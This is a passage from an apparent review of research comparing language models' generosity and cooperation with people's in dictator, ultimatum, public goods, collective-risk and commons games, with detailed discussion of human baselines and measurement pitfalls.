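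Small changes to the prompt greatly affected how much some of these models gave. Gemini gave far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin", and became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 gave close to half throughout. Einwiller and colleagues also had each model convert its own free-text answer into the amounts kept and given, so a model that confused the two in its answer could confuse them again in the conversion. They list an absence of self-interest or goals among the possible explanations for the giving. A player with no use for money loses nothing by giving it away, so even a gift of 90 percent would be poor evidence of concern for the recipient.

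Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models in *What Do LLMs Want?*. In their version of the game, the second player can refuse, but the first player then keeps the whole pot, so refusing doesn't hurt the first player. Most models still offered close to half. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little or nothing. Phi 4 justified one offer of 40 percent by saying that offers around that size are commonly accepted, which is a reason to be generous only in the ultimatum game.

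As in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the role in the prompt had a large effect on offers. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 51 percent when told to play the first player and 6 percent when told to advise that player. Llama 4 Scout went from 45 percent to 1 percent. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended offering about half even as advisers. When Cook and colleagues rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. A trader who refuses an institution a discount isn't obviously being unfair, so the models may have been responding to a real difference between the stories. But a model that gave the other side's payoff a fixed weight would have offered the same amount in both versions.

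Cook and colleagues also estimated b, the dislike of being ahead, from the models' choices. Converted from the logarithms they report, b is between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models with an estimate. For people, they cite inequality-aversion figures of 0.42 and 0.49, one for being ahead and one for being behind. Taken literally, a b above 1 means that a player would destroy a dollar of her own to reduce her lead by a dollar, but Cook and colleagues never offered the models that choice. In the formula, any b above 0.5 leads to an equal split, so the estimates mainly reflect how rarely the models departed from an equal split. A model that followed an equal-split rule would also get a high b.

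*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the same parameter from the average offer in ultimatum games. Such estimates have a further weakness, because a purely selfish proposer who expects low offers to be rejected would also appear guilty.

### The same models in both games

The most direct way to separate giving from fear of rejection is to have the same model play both games. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, did this with ten models, at stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. They adapted the instructions from an ultimatum experiment in north-east India, which point out that a proposer who wants as much money as possible should offer the minimum. They also told the models to answer as if they were human. Averaged over the five stakes, the models gave:

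| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |

Two of the model names are uncertain because Polachek and colleagues list GPT-5's identifier for "GPT-5.1" and Claude Opus 4.5's identifier for "Opus 4.1".

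People in the original experiment offered 19 percent on average after reading much the same advice to offer little. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 offered about twice as much, so excess generosity in the ultimatum game isn't confined to small or old models, although none of these three averaged more than half. Some of this generosity is strategic, since GPT-5.1 gave 11 percentage points less when the other player could not refuse, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 15 points less. Gemini gave 22 percent in the dictator game, below the usual human average of about 28 percent, but most people in dictator games are not first advised to give the minimum.

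Half of the models gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers. Neither altruism nor strategy explains this, since adding a risk of rejection should never lower an offer. The instructions may be responsible, because the ultimatum version includes a long argument that the responder should accept any positive sum, while the dictator version only states that giving the minimum leaves the proposer with the most. That longer argument may have led GPT-4 and Kimi to offer less.

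The averages also obscure erratic responses to the stake. As a dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 answers at each of three stakes (20, 200 and 200,000 rupees), but always gave only a fifth when the stake was 2,000 rupees. An equal-split rule would explain every result except the one at 2,000 rupees.

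## Public goods, shared resources and collective risk over repeated rounds

In a repeated game, players learn how others behave and can adjust, unlike a player who divides a sum with a stranger once. Researchers can therefore measure both how much players contribute and how their contributions change from round to round. A model might match people on one of these measures but not the other.

### Why people give less as the game goes on

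In a public goods game of ten rounds, people usually put about half their tokens in the pool at first and much less by the end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses data that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter collected from 96 people in St. Gallen. The participants played in groups of four, with 20 tokens a round and a return of 0.4 per token, as in the worked example earlier. Their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, and Teo gives 3 tokens as the human figure for the last round.

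Contributions can fall because people come to expect less from others, even if they are no less generous. Suppose three of the four players are conditional cooperators who contribute whatever the others gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth always contributes nothing. The three start at 10 tokens. Each sees the others give 10, 10 and 0, so each gives 6.7 in the second round, then 4.4, then 3.0, and about 0.3 by the tenth. Contributions can also fall in the last round if players know it is the last, because those who gave to encourage the others no longer have that reason to give.

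People's contributions decline over repeated rounds, so any measurement of excess altruism depends on the round. If models start at the same level as people and stay there, they will look no more altruistic than people in round 1 but several times as altruistic in round 10.

### Models that start near people and stay there

Teo had six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models from Alibaba, play the St. Gallen game in groups of four copies. Teo also varied the temperature, the numerical precision, the wording and whether the model was fine-tuned, for 360 combinations in all. On average, contributions rose slightly at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. In the combination with the steepest decline, they fell by 0.63 tokens a round, less than the average decline among human players.

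The table shows the fine-tuned models' average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in the last round with neutral wording. In the second version of the game, players could punish one another after each round by paying one token to take three from someone else.

| Players | No punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 |
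| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Without punishment, the models gave between 2.7 and 5 times as much as people in the last round, but their starting level was probably not unusual. Working backwards from these averages with the slopes above puts their first-round contributions at roughly 7 to 14 tokens, compared with about 10 for people. The estimate is rough because the slopes also cover base models and other wordings, but it suggests that the excess comes mostly from how contributions changed over the rounds.

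Without punishment, the models contributed more than people, but with it, people contributed more than any of the models. The threat of punishment raised human contributions by about 12 tokens and slightly lowered the models'. Several mid-sized models mostly punished the players who had contributed most, which gives players little reason to contribute. Teo's software counted unreadable punishment decisions as zero, so the models may have punished more than was recorded, but this doesn't affect the contributions in the table.

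To test whether the models' last-round contributions were an investment in later cooperation, Teo added the sentence "This is the final round" to the prompt. The 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature. It did respond to the general description of the game, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when told that each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another than when told there would be ten rounds. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a habit suited to the type of game and does not work out how to play the current round.

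Teo calls such models static *level-k* players. In level-k theory, a level-0 player doesn't reason about the others, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and so on. The theory suits the number-guessing game that Teo also tested, but it fits a single round of a public goods game poorly, because a self-interested player at every level above 0 would contribute nothing.

Another, simpler explanation for the flat paths is that the models do respond to one another, but no free-rider in the group pulls contributions down. Teo asked the models how much they would give if the others each gave a stated amount. For every extra token from the others, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, depending on temperature, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo cites for human conditional cooperators. If four copies of such a player each give 4 tokens plus half of what the others gave on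 average, all four settle at 8 tokens and stay there. A flat path among copies therefore doesn't establish that a model ignores what others do. Testing that requires grouping the model with players who behave differently.

### Ten players and one or two committed altruists

Hu and colleagues had language models play a public goods game with programs that contributed everything they had in every round. Each group had ten players and played ten rounds, and the pool was worth three times what the players put in. Zero, one or two of the players were these programs, and the rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The study ran 108 games and had no human comparison group.

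Without altruists, contributions started at about 55 percent of a player's wealth and then usually fell. The estimated decline was 3.1 percentage points a round, which would take a group from 55 percent to about 27 percent by the last round. One altruist almost cancelled the decline, and two turned it into a slow rise. GPT-4.1 started higher than DeepSeek and fell faster, while the estimates for Gemini imply a slight rise even without altruists.

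These models responded to their partners in the same general direction as human conditional cooperators, but they did not become more generous relative to what they expected others to give. With two altruists in the group, the models underestimated the others' contributions by about 5 points more than before, and their own contributions fell a further 4 points relative to those forecasts. Hu and colleagues then had each model play a single game with nine new strangers. Earlier experience with altruists generally made no difference in that game, except that GPT-4.1 gave more if it had played with two altruists and everyone's contributions had been public.

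The early contributions in this experiment are hard to interpret as altruism because players carried their wealth from round to round. A token contributed in round 1 made the other nine players richer, and they later contributed a share of that extra wealth. If they contribute 55 percent of what they hold in each of the next two rounds, a player who gives one token in round 1 and nothing afterwards gets 1.6 tokens back by the end of round 3. She profits even if nobody notices her contribution or tries to repay it. A token contributed in the second-to-last round would return only 0.75 tokens, and one contributed in the last round 0.3. At that level of cooperation, contributing is a sacrifice only in the last two rounds.

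The game with strangers avoids this problem. DeepSeek contributed about 4.1 of its 10 tokens, or 41 percent, and Teo's largest Qwen model contributed 40 percent in its last round. But by the thresholds calculated earlier, contributing in Hu and colleagues' game is worthwhile for a player who weights others' tokens at more than 0.26 of their own, assuming the pool was again tripled, while in Teo's game the weight must exceed 0.50. Someone who valued a stranger's token at a third of her own would contribute in the first game and keep everything in the second. Nearly equal contributions can therefore imply very different degrees of altruism, if they reflect altruism at all.

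The three-player games of Huynh and colleagues, described earlier, are another exception to the pattern of flat cooperation. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Haiku played ten rounds, a length known in advance. Cooperation started at roughly 40 to 60 percent and declined, more steeply when the prompts were in Vietnamese than in English, and by the end most players were keeping their money. The prompts assigned the models cooperative or selfish characters, so the starting level is weak evidence of how generous they are by default. Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso (2026) in which models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. Steady cooperation may be a trait of smaller or older models. Reasoning models can free-ride from early on, as a later section discusses.

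### A network in which people cooperated more

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared models with people directly and on a larger scale by repeating a human experiment with a language model in each person's place. They used two networks, a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbours each and a network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In every round, each player chose to cooperate or defect with all of her neighbours at once. She earned 7 from each cooperating neighbour if she cooperated and 10 if she defected, but nothing from a neighbour who defected, whatever she chose. No player knew how many rounds there would be.

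Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine open models on the grid and continued with a version of Llama 4, whose overall cooperation was closest to people's. They also ran both networks with the connections reshuffled every round. Averaged over all rounds, the shares of cooperative choices were:

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% |
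| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 32.2% | 36.1% |

The model cooperated less than people in three of the four conditions. Its cooperation changed over time much as theirs did, dropping early and then staying fairly stable. This is nearly the reverse of Teo's result, where the models' cooperation probably started near the human level but then did not decline as people's did.

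Llama 4's prompt gave it the goal of maximising its own earnings, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose it from nine models because it resembled people, so its behaviour doesn't show that it is selfish by default. Qwen3 32B cooperated the most of the nine. Cooperating also lowered a player's own earnings only slightly. If 30 percent of a player's neighbours cooperate, cooperating lowers her earnings by an average of 0.9 per neighbour and raises each neighbour's by 9.1. In a single round, it is therefore worthwhile if she gives her neighbours' earnings at least about 0.10 of the weight she gives her own, which is the average weight Goeree and colleagues estimated for American students.

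Although the averages match closely, the individuals behave differently. Some people on the fixed grid cooperated most of the time and others hardly ever, so their cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, against 7 for the model's copies. The copies also followed different rules from people. After defecting on the grid, they responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the copies with players who chose at random, some of the averages and spreads moved closer to the human ones, but the rules still didn't match. A population can therefore match the human cooperation rate, and even its change over the rounds, without containing anyone who behaves like a human conditional cooperator.

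It is uncertain how far any of these results extends to other models. According to Teo, cooperation varied 48-fold among the 25 models in Affonso's benchmark. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) simulated 225 residents choosing where to live and found that o3-mini put its own interest first by default, while Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the common good.

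### Paying to prevent a disaster

Public goods games reward every contribution a little, but a *collective-risk dilemma* has no multiplier, and contributions pay off only if the group reaches a target. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave this game to five models that were in use in October 2026. Some of these researchers also worked on the three-player games above.

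Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

If all six players pay their share, each ends with 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each ends with 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of loss. The two are equal when p is one half. At a risk of 90 percent, players in a group that pays nothing average 4 units each, so paying is clearly better for everyone. At 10 percent they average 36, which is 16 more than if the group had met the target. Someone who cared only about the group's average earnings would therefore pay at 90 percent but not at 10. Human groups behaved roughly like this in the original experiment,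 published by Milinski and colleagues in 2008. They met the target in half of the games at 90 percent and in none at 10.

Huynh and colleagues ran 110 games per model, each played by six copies of that model, with the collective risk ranging from zero to certainty. The best possible payoff averages 25.5 units per player across those games.

| Model | Paid per player at zero risk | Games that met the target | Average payoff |
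|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The models paid close to 20 units at every risk level above zero, except Grok, which paid far more. Four of the five models also paid when there was no risk. Those payments prevented nothing, lowered the payer's earnings and raised nobody else's, so they were not altruistic. The payments at low positive risk are more ambiguous, because a player who strongly dislikes the chance of ending with nothing might prefer a certain 20 units to a gamble worth 36 on average.

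Almost every copy of Gemini contributed 2 units in every round of a game. Qwen3 also contributed 2 a round for nine rounds, but almost every copy gave nothing in the tenth. Its groups therefore collected about 108 of the 120 units and missed the target, which one more round at the usual rate would have met. At a risk of 90 percent, this is clearly worse than the human record. Grok's groups passed the target early and kept contributing to a pool that was already safe. Grok gave away the most of the five models, and its groups ended up the poorest.

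Wording explains some of this. Replacing moral phrases such as a "must" about the target with neutral ones made little difference at zero risk. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final cash mattered, average payments at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3 for Claude and from 20.0 to 1.4 for Gemini, but Grok still paid 36.7. Even with this addition, Claude and Gemini paid about 20 at a risk of 10 percent. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the choice with the higher average payoff at a given risk, but this barely affected what they paid.

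Huynh and colleagues also placed one copy of a model with five programs that followed fixed rules, a test that Teo's design did not include. Four of the five models adjusted their contributions far more to the kind of partner than to the level of risk. Claude contributed about 8 units in total when its partners never contributed, compared with about 21 among its own copies. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 4.5 with partners that always gave the maximum, since they would reach the target without it. Qwen3 did the opposite of a conditional cooperator and contributed about 30 units with partners that gave nothing, 12 of them after the target was out of reach. Those 12 units could not help anyone, though the model could have miscounted because the prompt did not display the running total.

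The fixed habits also caused failures when different models were grouped together. Groups of six Gemini copies always met the target, but when Huynh and colleagues replaced one copy with Qwen3, only 11 of 30 groups met it. Each Gemini copy contributed exactly its share, so the group fell short if Qwen3 skipped the last round. Groups of Claude or Grok could still meet the target with Qwen3 because they habitually contributed more than their share.

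### Running down a shared stock

Fishing from a common lake raises a similar difficulty, because the right amount of restraint depends on what everyone else takes. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when even emptying the lake would give them only 8 tonnes each. Researchers who measured only the first month would still judge the fishers considerate, because each took 12 tonnes when an equal split of the whole stock would have given them 20 each.

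*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of language models in such settings. It simulated communities that shared a fishery, a pasture or an environment exposed to pollution, and many of the models used up the resource. Models give generous answers to single questions, but a model can endorse sharing and still fail to work out how much a group can safely take, or to keep the group to that amount for months.

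The models tested in GovSim are now several generations old, so its rates of collapse are not a guide to current systems. Newer models may still have the same weakness. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens in which 35 open models played a collective-risk game and made decisions that were far from the best outcome for the group.

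## Which people count as the comparison

The human figures given so far come from very different groups, including a representative sample of Americans answering vignettes, 96 people in St. Gallen contributing tokens, and villagers in north-east India dividing rupees. "More altruistic than humans" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher states which humans and what they were doing.

### Averages and distributions

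Researchers usually take the human figure for the dictator game from *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments. People gave away about 28 percent on average, but few gave close to that amount. About 36 percent gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half and 5 percent gave everything. This implies that those who gave anything gave about 44 percent on average (28 divided by 0.64).

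In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave about 46 percent when its prompt assigned it no character. How generous that is depends on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | Gift | Llama's 46 percent is |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested prediction | 0% | 46 points above |
| All human dictators | 28% | 18 points above |
| Human dictators who gave something | about 44% | 2 points above |
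| Human dictators who split equally | 50% | 4 points below |

All four comparisons are correct. Llama gave far more than the average player in the dictator game, but about as much as a typical player who gave anything. Most of the gap between Llama and the average arises because a third of people keep everything, which lowers the average.

Averages can be just as misleading for models. A model that always gives half and a model that gives everything in half of its answers and nothing in the rest both average 50 percent, and only the distribution of their answers shows the difference.

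*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of whole distributions. Mei and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play dictator, ultimatum, trust, public goods and repeated prisoner's dilemma games that people had already played on MobLab, an online platform for classroom experiments. Teo's review of such studies, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), gives the number of people as 88,595. Mei and colleagues drew one choice from the model and one from a random person, and checked which was more common among people. They concluded that GPT-4 was "statistically indistinguishable from a random human", but found that when the models' choices differed from the average or most common human choice, the models tended to be more altruistic and cooperative.

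Those two findings are compatible, because a model can pass this test and still show excess altruism, as Engel's figures show. If giving nothing is the only choice more common among people than giving half, a model that always gives half loses the comparison against the 36 percent who gave nothing, ties with the 17 percent who gave half and wins against the other 47 percent. It passes as human more easily than a typical person does, although it gives 22 percentage points more than the average person.

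Mei and colleagues tested two systems from one developer. Polachek and colleagues later tested ten models from five developers in the ultimatum game, and their results make it harder to generalise about language models. Four models consistently offered more than people, two consistently offered less, and the other four offered more at some stakes and less at others.

### Many answers from one model

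Polachek and colleagues asked each model each question 150 times. That is more like asking one person 150 times, wiping her memory in between, than like asking 150 people.

Suppose a model's gifts average 46 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of 150 answers then has a standard error of 5/√150, or about 0.4 points. For 150 people whose gifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is about 2 points. The model's average is five times as precise, but only as an estimate of how that model answers that prompt. Ten thousand more answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a stake of 200 rupees would not have shown that its gifts in the dictator game drop from half to a fifth at 2,000 rupees.

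To estimate how generous language models are in general, a researcher has to sample different models and wordings. A significance test that treats 150 runs as 150 individuals will overstate the evidence. Llama 4's copies varied little in the network games, and Teo cites market experiments by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025) that also found less variety in the models' behaviour than in people's.

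### Who the people were and what they were paid

Students are the cheapest participants, but they are young, and age may affect how much people contribute. The review *Aging and wisdom* found only one study of age in public goods games, in which middle-aged people contributed more than younger or older ones. If that holds generally, a model will look more altruistic when compared with students than with a representative sample.

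The human baseline also depends on how experienced the players are. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) combined 27 studies with 711 groups of participants and found that experienced players contributed less, while children contributed more than adults. Online workers who have taken part in many such studies may therefore set a lower baseline than newcomers. It is unclear which group is the fairer comparison for a model whose training text probably included many descriptions of the game.

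The data also do not support a single human baseline for all cultures. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. Responders' behavior varied by world region, but proposers' behavior did not. Engel found that people in less developed countries gave more in the dictator game. *Social preferences across different populations* contrasts this with evidence that offers in both games rise with market integration, which usually accompanies development. The two findings seem to conflict, so it is hard to predict whether replacing an American baseline with a worldwide one would raise or lower a model's excess altruism.

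A model never plays for money it can spend, so comparing it with paid participants will exaggerate its excess altruism if people give less when the money is real. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues tested this in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (1994) by running dictator and ultimatum games with and without pay. Dictators gave less with real money, but ultimatum offers hardly changed. That makes sense, because giving away imaginary money costs a dictator nothing, while a proposer who takes the game seriously has a reason to make an acceptable offer either way. Unpaid people are therefore the closer match for a model's dictator gifts, and Engel's 28 percent is probably too low a baseline.

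The amount at stake also matters. In the Indian experiment that Polachek and colleagues adapted, 916 people played for sums worth between 1.6 and 1,600 hours of local wages, and proposers offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Oosterbeek and colleagues found the same pattern across studies. When a prompt offers a model $10,000, the right comparison is with people dividing a large sum, but few experimenters can afford such a study.

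Paid dictator games differ in which decisions are paid out. Some experimenters pay out every dictator's decision, while others have everybody decide and then pay out a randomly chosen half of the decisions. *Incentivization matters*, by Grech, Nax and Soos, lists which arrangement each study in Engel's meta-analysis used and corrects some of the averages he entered.

### The same game, in the same round

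A human baseline is useful only if the people faced the same rules as the models. In the Indian experiment, people who had read advice to offer little offered 19 percent on average, less than half the usual 40 percent. The 19 percent is the fairer baseline for the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested, because the models read much the same advice. Six of them offered clearly more than 19 percent on average, but only GPT-5.1 offered more than 40 percent, so a comparison with the usual figure would have shown almost no excess.

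A small change in the options can matter as much as the instructions. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed the data behind Engel's study and largely confirmed his results. The important exception was that people gave substantially less in experiments where dictators could also take money from the recipient.

In public goods games, people's contributions depend heavily on the marginal per-capita return. In *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, contributions rose steeply as the return went from 0.37 to 0.55 and hardly at all above 0.7. Experiments on models have used returns from 0.30 to 0.97, so no single human average is a suitable comparison for all of them. Zelmer found that contributions were also higher when players could talk and when groups stayed together, and lower when the experimenter first asked players what they expected others to contribute. Hu and colleagues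 asked their models for such a forecast in every round, so people who weren't asked for one would give a slightly too high baseline for those models.

Whether a model seems more or less altruistic than people can depend on which round is compared. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, analysed 237 public goods games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at an average of 49 percent of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, people would give about 27 percent in the tenth round and average 38 percent over all ten, which is very close to Zelmer's average of 37.7 percent, as quoted in *Aging and wisdom*. A model that contributed 45 percent in every round would therefore give 4 points less than people in the first round, but 7 points more over the whole game and 18 points more in the last round.

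The human decline itself depends on the game. Burton-Chellew and West argue that many players start out confused and learn from their own earnings that contributing costs them money. The lesson is harder to learn when the other players' contributions swamp the effect of one's own. They measure a player's influence over her own payoff as

(1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m(N − 1)),

with m and N as before. The numerator is the most she can cost herself, and the denominator adds the most that the others can give her. In the four-player worked example, with m at 0.4, her influence is one third. In Hu and colleagues' groups of ten, with m at 0.3, it is about one fifth. Across the 237 games, contributions fell faster where influence was greater, so the human path from a group of four isn't a fair baseline for a group of ten.

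### What people think right and what game theory predicts

People don't always do what they think they should. Someone asked how a player in the dictator game ought to divide $100 with a stranger may well say that the stranger should get $50, even if she would give only $20 herself. A model that also answers $50 agrees with her judgement, but its answer is $30 more than she would give. A model's advice should therefore be compared with the advice people give, and its own choices with the choices people make. Both baselines are different from a prediction of what people will do.

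Game theory provides a baseline that doesn't depend on human behavior. It predicts that a self-interested player gives and contributes nothing. By this standard, nearly two thirds of people in the dictator role are altruistic, and a model that gives 20 percent is generous even though it gives less than the average person. A study that finds altruism relative to this prediction therefore hasn't shown that a model is more altruistic than people.

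Burton-Chellew and West object that the self-interested prediction is also the wrong standard for people, because it assumes that they understand the game. In one of their experiments, people repeatedly put virtual money into a "black box" without knowing the payoff rule or that other people were involved, so they could not have been trying to help anyone. In groups of three with m at 0.4, they put in 46 percent at first and 15 percent by the end of 16 rounds, much as people do in an ordinary public goods game. In ten games where m was above 1, so that contributing everything was best for both the player and the group, people still started at only 66 percent.

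Burton-Chellew and West conclude from this evidence that people in general are not motivated by altruism in these games. Other researchers disagree, and some have estimated that only 4 to 10 percent of participants are confused. The dispute is a reason not to treat 49 percent as a measure of human kindness. If confusion accounts for part of that figure, a model could match it by being kinder than people or by being equally confused.

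### What the published comparisons report

Teo, who also ran the Qwen experiments described earlier, reviewed fifteen comparisons of models with people published between 2022 and 2026. The review, dated May 2026, finds that the direction of the differences is very consistent but their size is almost impossible to establish. Teo worked largely from abstracts, which seldom reported an effect size, and the studies measured different outcomes and mostly took their human figures from earlier literature. Teo could verify only one pair of numbers for a cooperation game. In Brookins and DeBacker (2023), GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 percent for people.

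The consistency is less impressive than it sounds because Teo counts a model as fitting the pattern if it is fairer than people, more cooperative, or closer to the game-theoretic solution. In a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma, the last criterion conflicts with the first two, because the solution is to give nothing or to defect. The review includes an ultimatum study by Kitadai and colleagues (2024) in which models that reasoned better moved towards the theoretical solution and away from human behaviour, which is evidence against general excess altruism. Llama 3, also in the review, cooperated less than people, and two of the listed studies had no human participants.

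Teo's explanation doesn't fit the altruism results well either. The explanation is that people depart from the classical solution because they cannot fully compute it, while models retrieve it from textbooks in their training data. If so, GPT-3.5 should have defected in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, one of the most widely taught examples in game theory, but it cooperated more often than people did.

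Readers can interpret a claim of excess only if researchers report the complete rules, including the stakes, the group size, the return on a contribution and the wording shown to the human participants and to the models. Researchers also have to report the number of participants, their country and the type of sample, along with whether participants made choices, gave advice or judged, and whether they were paid for their decisions. The results should include the distribution of choices for both people and models, round by round in a repeated game, and the size of the excess in percentage points or money. The margin of error should reflect how much a model's answers change with the wording, and researchers should report the number of models and prompts separately from the number of repeated runs.

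## Whether it matters that the choice is real

People usually give away less in the dictator game when the money is real. If language models do the same, their answers to hypothetical questions overstate how much they would give when something is at stake. This is harder to test with a model, which can't spend what it keeps and normally has no memory of the game after the conversation ends.

Researchers can easily make the recipient's gain real, for example by sending a charity whatever the model donates. The donation is then a *consequential choice*, one that changes something outside the model's answer. It is less clear what a model could lose by donating.

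Experiments on models can be sorted into five levels, according to how much depends on the answer. With a donation to charity, they would look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Self-description | The model rates how generous it is. |
| Hypothetical choice | The model decides how much of an imaginary $100 to donate. |
| Choice presented as real | The researcher tells the model that the charity will get the money. |
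| Payoffs carried out | The researcher also sends the money. |
| Outcome that changes the work | The model writes a better essay when a donation depends on it. |

The difference between the third and fourth levels affects the charity but usually not the model's answers. A model answers from the text in its prompt, and the researcher pays afterwards, so if two prompts have identical wording, the payment can't affect the answers unless the model can check it, such as by looking up an account balance. A model that answers differently when told the payoffs are real is therefore responding to the wording. People also have to trust the researcher that the payoffs are real, but they may have seen earlier participants leave with cash.

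### Self-descriptions and forced choices

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared the first two levels in 24 models. Each model first described itself by rating 15 statements about its altruism from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.65, which Andric rescaled to 77.5 percent of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. The models then faced 17 dilemmas with two options each, such as spending a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. They picked the option that favoured others 65.6 percent of the time, 11.9 percentage points below the rescaled score.

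The gap between questionnaire and dilemma scores varied greatly across models. Grok 4 Fast scored 89 percent on the questionnaire and 56 percent on the dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 and 85 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B, which rated itself lowest, scored 45 and 62 percent. Of the 24 models, 18 scored more than 5 points higher on the questionnaire than on the dilemmas.

Andric calls this a "virtue signaling gap", but the two percentages measure different things. A model that scores 77.5 percent on the questionnaire hasn't claimed that it would choose the altruistic option 77.5 percent of the time. Someone can agree that she is generous and still think that a friend with $100 shouldn't donate all of it, yet in one dilemma the only other option was to keep all of it. Another dilemma offers a choice between swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help, and it counts waiting as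 selfish even though a lifeguard might recommend it.

A habit of agreeing could also raise scores on the questionnaire, because apparently only three of the 15 statements were worded so that agreement implied selfishness. A model that answered 6 to everything would average 5.2, which is 70 percent of the way up the seven-point scale, whatever its view of its own altruism. Andric lists this habit as a possible explanation. Braun's experiments, described earlier, found a bias towards "no" instead, but they did not use a seven-point scale.

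The dilemmas are an even weaker measure of conduct. Andric told the models that they were advising a friend, to discourage evasive answers, and acknowledges that the result therefore measures what they recommend for others. The answers also don't establish excess altruism, because Andric compared the 65.6 percent with chance and not with people's answers.

With only 17 dilemmas, the standard error of one model's score is about 12 percentage points, as large as the average gap. Neither asking each question three times nor averaging over 24 models reduces this error much, since all the models answered the same 17 dilemmas.

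### How the way of asking changes the gap

Economists distinguish between *stated preferences*, which people report, and *revealed preferences*, which researchers infer from people's choices. Andric's questionnaire measures stated preferences, and the dilemmas are meant to measure revealed preferences. A gap between the two is easy to interpret only if each stays much the same however researchers measure it.

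A pilot version of Andric's dilemmas included a middle option that balanced self and others, and every model chose it every time. Differences between the models' preferences appeared only after Andric removed that option.

A forced choice can therefore produce apparent preferences where there are none. Suppose a model has no preference in half of the dilemmas and picks the altruistic option in 50 percent of those, by chance or because of some detail of wording. In the other half it has a clear preference and picks the altruistic option 80 percent of the time. Its overall score is 65 percent, close to the average that Andric found, but this score understates its altruism where it has a preference and doesn't show that it often has none.

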